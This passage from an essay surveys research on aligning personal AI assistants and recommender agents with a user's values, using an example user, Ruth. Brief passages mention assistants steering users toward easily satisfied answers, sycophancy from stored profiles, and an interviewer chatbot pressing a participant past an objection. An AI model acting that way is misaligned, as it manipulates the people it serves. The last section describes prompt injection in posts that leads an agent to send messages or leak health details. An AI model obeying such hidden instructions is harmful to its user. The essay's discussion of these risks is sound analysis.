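| Fix a spreadsheet formula | Whether it works on the rows in view | Usually, unless an unusual row breaks it |
| Book a flight | What the assistant reports | Only if the booking exists |
| Say who was right in a quarrel | Whether the answer is welcome | Often not |
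| Confirm a suspicion about colleagues | Whether the answer is welcome | Perhaps, even if the suspicion is false |

These are predictions. Testing them would mean asking the same people to rate the same answers twice, which none of these studies did.

The subject of a conversation is only a rough guide to how far the user's approval can be trusted. A programmer who asks whether her design is brilliant wants validation as much as Ruth does, so her thumbs-up deserves the same caution. If Ruth asks the assistant to correct the spelling in an apology she has written to her sister, her approval is good evidence that the corrections are right. If the assistant wrote the whole apology, her thumbs-up would show that she liked it, but not whether it would still sound like her after she had sent it.

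## Which methods could carry over to personal AI assistants

An assistant could ask Ruth, a few days after she sent the apology, whether it still sounded like her. Retrospective ratings of feeds use the same idea. Value profiles, interviews and shared values could carry over too. Researchers have tried parts of each method on assistants, mostly in simulations or single sessions.

### Ratings after the fact

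To use retrospective ratings, an assistant would keep a record of its advice and later ask users how it turned out. Its developers would then train it towards the kind of advice people still endorse. But they might wait weeks for each answer, and many users would have forgotten the advice or wouldn't reply. The outcome is also a noisy measure of the advice, since a user's sister, for example, could take a good apology badly.

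*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating the outcome and showing it to evaluators before they rate an answer. Suppose a shopper asks whether a camera works underwater, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The shopper would be pleased at first, but the camera breaks in the simulated future, so the answer gets a low rating. In three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. This is the closest test of retrospective ratings for assistants, but the method depends on the simulation being right, and it is harder to predict how Ruth's sister will take an apology than whether a camera will break underwater.

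*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents another method, which learns from users' follow-up messages because they often reveal mistakes. If someone asks for a one-word answer and gets a sentence, they will probably complain. The method shows the model the complaint, checks which words of the original answer now look less probable, and trains the model to make those words less likely. This feedback usually covers only what happens before the next message. If Ruth replies "perfect, thanks" to a draft, sends it, and regrets it the next morning, the method learns only from her thanks.

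### Value profiles

In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted Schwartz's questionnaire to such requests. A language model first labels how relevant each of the 19 values is to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Then

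priority of a value = importance to the person × relevance to the question

Importance is relative to the person's average across their values, so it is negative for values they care about less than that average. Suppose Ruth asks whether to accept a promotion that would take her away from patients.

| Value | Importance to Ruth | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for others | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
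| Independence of action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Personal security | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Tolerance | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The assistant receives only the top two values, caring and independence, along with an instruction to play down achievement, which is relevant but unimportant to her.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 real value profiles and invented dilemmas, using a small open model. Other language models rated how strongly each answer expressed each value and how well it was reasoned. They measured the match as the rank correlation between the values expressed in the answer and the person's own.

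| What the model received | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus training to express them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts made almost no difference, and a few relevant values worked better than the whole profile. Human readers noticed much less of a change. When 51 people rated answers from the first and fourth conditions, their scores for the selected values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a 1-to-6 scale. The method worked worst for people who put power or achievement first.

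The study measured which values the answers expressed, not whether anyone made a better decision. Playing down achievement does little harm in a feed, where Ruth would see fewer posts about other people's promotions. But an assistant that played it down when giving advice could leave out a pay rise she needs. It seems safer to use the profile to decide what to stress, while still mentioning any serious consideration that ranks low in it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that answers matched to someone's values are likely to persuade them more, which could help anyone trying to sell Ruth something.

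Their questionnaire has 57 items, but an assistant may not need that many. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained a model on several thousand British and American respondents' answers to the World Values Survey. For each new person, the model picks the question whose answer should best predict their other answers, and stops when no remaining question would add much. It stopped after 6% of the survey's questions and kept 94% of the improvement that complete answers gave.

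It is less clear that such a model learns values that apply to new subjects. Within the World Values Survey, information about the person raised prediction accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. In a second survey, the researchers used people's abstract beliefs about the world to predict their opinions on medicine, science and risk, and the gain was only 2 points. Every method did poorly at personalising predictions in that survey, so the questions may partly explain the small gain. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a short questionnaire could guide an assistant through everything a person might ask.

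### What assistants remember

Assistants already build rough profiles from earlier conversations. According to *PersistBench* (2026), they usually store facts and preferences and add them to the start of every new chat. A note that Ruth loves gossip may therefore be in the chat when she asks for help with a letter to her landlord.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether assistants can tell when a remembered preference applies, and describes how misusing one makes the experience worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tries to learn when preferences apply by having users compare answers that use the same memories in different ways, then training a reward model on their choices. These comparisons could help an assistant avoid irrelevant or intrusive references to someone's past. But they are still immediate judgements, and people might favour memories that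 flatter them. PersistBench raises a similar concern, that stored profiles could make assistants more sycophantic.

How far an assistant can generalise also depends on what it stores about a user. Storing that she "likes celebrity gossip" helps only with choosing gossip, but storing that she "wants something undemanding after a late shift" could also help the assistant plan her week, because it is closer to the reason for the preference. To check whether assistants make such inferences correctly, researchers need records of what the same people did in different parts of their lives. *MemoryCD* (2026) provides a test built from real records of this kind, whereas an earlier test used behaviour simulated by language models.

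### Five minutes of questions

An assistant can also ask users about their preferences. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgements of new cases. Each of the 388 participants was given one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

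In most comparisons, asking people questions led to better predictions than using the paragraphs they wrote. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs for all three subjects, although the difference for the bread question could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Some had described their preferences badly. For example, one wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

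Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's minds. The people GPT-4 questioned judged the new cases much like the people who wrote paragraphs. But the researchers could easily have missed a small shift, because they had only 20 to 30 people per method for each topic. The new cases also stayed within the topic of the interview, so the results don't show whether Ruth's answers about stolen bread would help an assistant advise her about an unpaid bus fare.

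### The moral graph

The most developed attempt to elicit values for an assistant concerns how it should treat everyone, not just one user. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interviewed people about their values, asked which values were wiser, and combined the answers into a "moral graph".

Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 interviewer then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. When people began with a slogan or a rule, as they often did, the interviewer asked what the rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It also asked what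 they or that person had paid attention to at the time.

The answers became a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list leaves out purely practical criteria. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second would go on the card. The values on these cards are much narrower than Schwartz's. "Honesty" could be split into one card about admitting doubt and another about speaking from the heart.

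The system merged cards that expressed the same value. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get there. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. A new value counted as wiser in a given context if people who learned to choose by it no longer needed the old one, because it clarified what mattered about the old value or balanced it with something else. When a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one.

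The researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, to find the winning value for each context. Suppose people judge "setting an example" wiser than both "obedience" and "discipline", and judge "curiosity" wiser than "setting an example". In a simplified version, each value starts with one point and passes its total to the value judged wiser than it, so "curiosity" wins with four points.

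| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0 | 1 |
| Discipline | 0 | 1 |
| Setting an example | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Curiosity | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Curiosity ranks first, although fewer arrows point to it, because it was judged wiser than a value that had itself been judged wiser than two others. This ranking assumes that curiosity is also wiser than obedience, but nobody in the example was asked to compare them.

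An assistant would identify the context at each step of a conversation, look up the winning card and use its list to shape the answer. Developers could also train a model by rating its answers against the cards. When the paper appeared, nobody had trained a model this way, and the researchers had only demonstrated the idea by giving cards to GPT-4 in a sample conversation.

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, who typically took 15 minutes. Of these, 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the judgements contradicted one another. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. The process also scored higher on such questions than two comparison exercises in which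 people voted on short statements.

These are good results for a process on such divisive subjects, but they only show that people liked the process, and the winning values could still be unwise. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like progress, so a "yes" may partly reflect a persuasive story. Researchers could test this by giving some people a story that runs the other way, from curiosity to discipline. If many of them approved of that change too, the arrows would be weak evidence of wisdom. Each arrow also rests on few judgements. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgements, or at most about 15 per arrow on average.

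Klingefjord and colleagues report some evidence that the graph brings out expertise. People who said they had had or considered an abortion produced the "informed autonomy" card more often than any other. It rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. However, this is one value in one scenario, and the card came from about 13 of the 60 people with that experience. The researchers also found that people were just as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). They take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but the cards might also be vague enough to suit almost any question.

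For a personal assistant, the moral graph is closest to the shared values that some researchers build into feeds. Unlike bridging, which would keep values that people from opposed groups already approve of, the graph can favour a value that few people started with. With either method, Ruth would get the same winning value as everyone else in the same context. An assistant could perhaps build a small graph from her own cards and her judgements of which are wiser, but this is untested. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) instead proposes using such structured descriptions of values more widely, in institutions as well as in AI models.

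### What changes when software can act

A feed algorithm repeatedly ranks posts, so a platform can learn from millions of similar cases. But a personal assistant might help the same person with a letter and then with a quarrel, and a value that guides one task may be irrelevant to the other.

Its mistakes can also cost far more. Ruth can scroll past a bad post, but she can't take back a message to her sister. How sure an assistant should be before acting therefore depends on what it is about to do:

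expected cost of acting = chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure what Ruth wants, and interrupting her with a question causes one unit of annoyance. Wrongly hiding a gossip clip causes two units, and sending the wrong message causes 100. The expected annoyance from acting without asking is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for the clip and 0.1 × 100 = 10 units for the message, so the assistant should hide the clip without asking but ask before it sends the message.

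An assistant may also have far more information about its user than a feed does, because people tell it about their health, money and relationships. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can exploit an agent's long-term memory to obtain private information. Declining to answer questions offers only limited protection, since Xu and colleagues' model predicted many answers from very few.

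Finally, the assistant that interviews Ruth may later be trained on how satisfied she is. It could raise its score by steering her towards answers that are easy to satisfy, much as a feed can change the preferences it is meant to serve. An interviewer can push people past an objection even without that incentive. In one published moral graph interview, a Christian participant wanted a card about following one's religion to apply only to Christians. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the study was looking for values to guide a shared model. The participant eventually accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the transcript shows no revised card.

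One precaution would be to have a separate system conduct the interviews and not train it on satisfaction ratings. Ruth should also be able to read and correct whatever it records.

### More videos at midnight

Suppose that on Sunday Ruth tells her assistant she wants to stop watching videos by 11:30 on work nights. On Tuesday at midnight, she asks it for more gossip. The assistant could respond in three ways.

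| Response | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comply: play more videos | Ruth has had a terrible shift and knowingly makes an exception | She is acting on the impulse she wanted help with |
| Ask: "Do you still want to stop at half past eleven?" | Her plans have changed in a way the assistant can't see | She says whatever gets her the videos fastest |
| Remind: mention the time and Sunday's plan once, then play the videos if she still wants them | She has lost track of time | She learns to ignore the reminder, or feels scolded |

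If the assistant complies, Sunday's conversation was pointless. Asking is more respectful, but it makes Ruth reconsider her whole plan when she is least inclined to. A reminder seems the best default, because it gives her the two facts she is most likely to be overlooking and leaves the decision to her. An unwelcome reminder would take a few seconds of her time. Refusing would be paternalistic unless she had asked for a lock and could remove it.

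The assistant could avoid much of the problem by asking Ruth on Sunday what it should do if she wants videos after half past eleven. She might say, "Remind me once, but not after a bad shift." Since Ruth may misjudge on Sunday what she will need on Tuesday, the assistant could also ask on Wednesday afternoon whether she was glad she had kept watching. If she usually was, the plan is probably wrong, and the assistant should suggest a later time to stop.

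Her value profile wouldn't settle the matter, because it is the same on both nights. Forethought's sketch of "guardian angels" comes closer. These systems would warn people when they may be about to do something they would seriously regret, and help them think about what they endorse. The idea is untested, and none of the experiments above examined a conflict between an earlier plan and a present request.

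### Letting an assistant choose the feed

Ruth's assistant could also choose the videos itself. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that such assistants should replace the platforms' recommenders. Today's recommenders work out what a post is about and who will like it largely from the behaviour of huge numbers of people. This requires constant tracking and favours the biggest platforms, which have the most data. A language model can read the post and the user's stated goals directly, so a small company, or even a person with a good enough computer, could run a recommender without recording anyone's clicks.

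Such an agent would keep a description of Ruth's preferences that she could edit, and a record of what it had already shown her. It would search many services for posts and could explain each choice. For someone who checks X only for AI papers, it could get them from research sites instead, so it wouldn't depend on the posts a platform had selected. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) had earlier called such agents "Attention Guardians". *iAgent* (2025) proposes a less radical arrangement, in which the platform keeps its recommender and an agent between the recommender and the user protects the user.

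Lazar and colleagues did not build such an agent, and they say that only full prototypes can settle the objections to one. They concede that language models are less efficient than existing recommenders but expect the gap to close, which seems reasonable. They say less about user effort. People like feeds that require none, and the paper offers no easy solution beyond careful design. The disappointment of users in the Bonsai trial suggests that this is a serious problem.

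Agents may also have trouble getting access to posts. Lazar and colleagues think agents could collect them even from platforms that restrict automated access. *Frontier AI Ethics* expects the major platforms to keep agents out, and sees more promise in open networks such as Mastodon. If the major platforms do keep agents out, Ruth would miss her sister's posts, just as she would with a custom feed on Bluesky.

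Agents could also concentrate power. If most people used an agent from the same company, that company would control what they saw and know much more about them than a platform does now. The paper acknowledges this risk and recommends that users have tight control over their own profiles. Models that people can run themselves would help if enough people chose them.

The security objection seems stronger than the paper allows. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the agent in a post or web page. Lazar and colleagues accept that no current language model is immune, but say the threat is not clearly worse than the present situation. A hostile post can already upset Ruth, but an agent that followed hidden instructions could also send messages in her name or reveal what she told it about her health. An agent that chooses videos doesn't need access to her messages or bank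 account, so its designers could at least withhold both.

The paper argues that people can already put themselves in filter bubbles and mostly don't. But an agent that followed Ruth's profile closely could narrow her feed without her choosing it. She could ask for more variety only if she noticed the change.

The last objection is that people enjoy social media partly because they see what others see. Lazar and colleagues answer that designers can decide when an agent should explore alone and when it should bring people together. Ruth and her sister would need their agents to bring them together. Even if each agent found the perfect gossip for one sister, the two could have nothing to message each other about.
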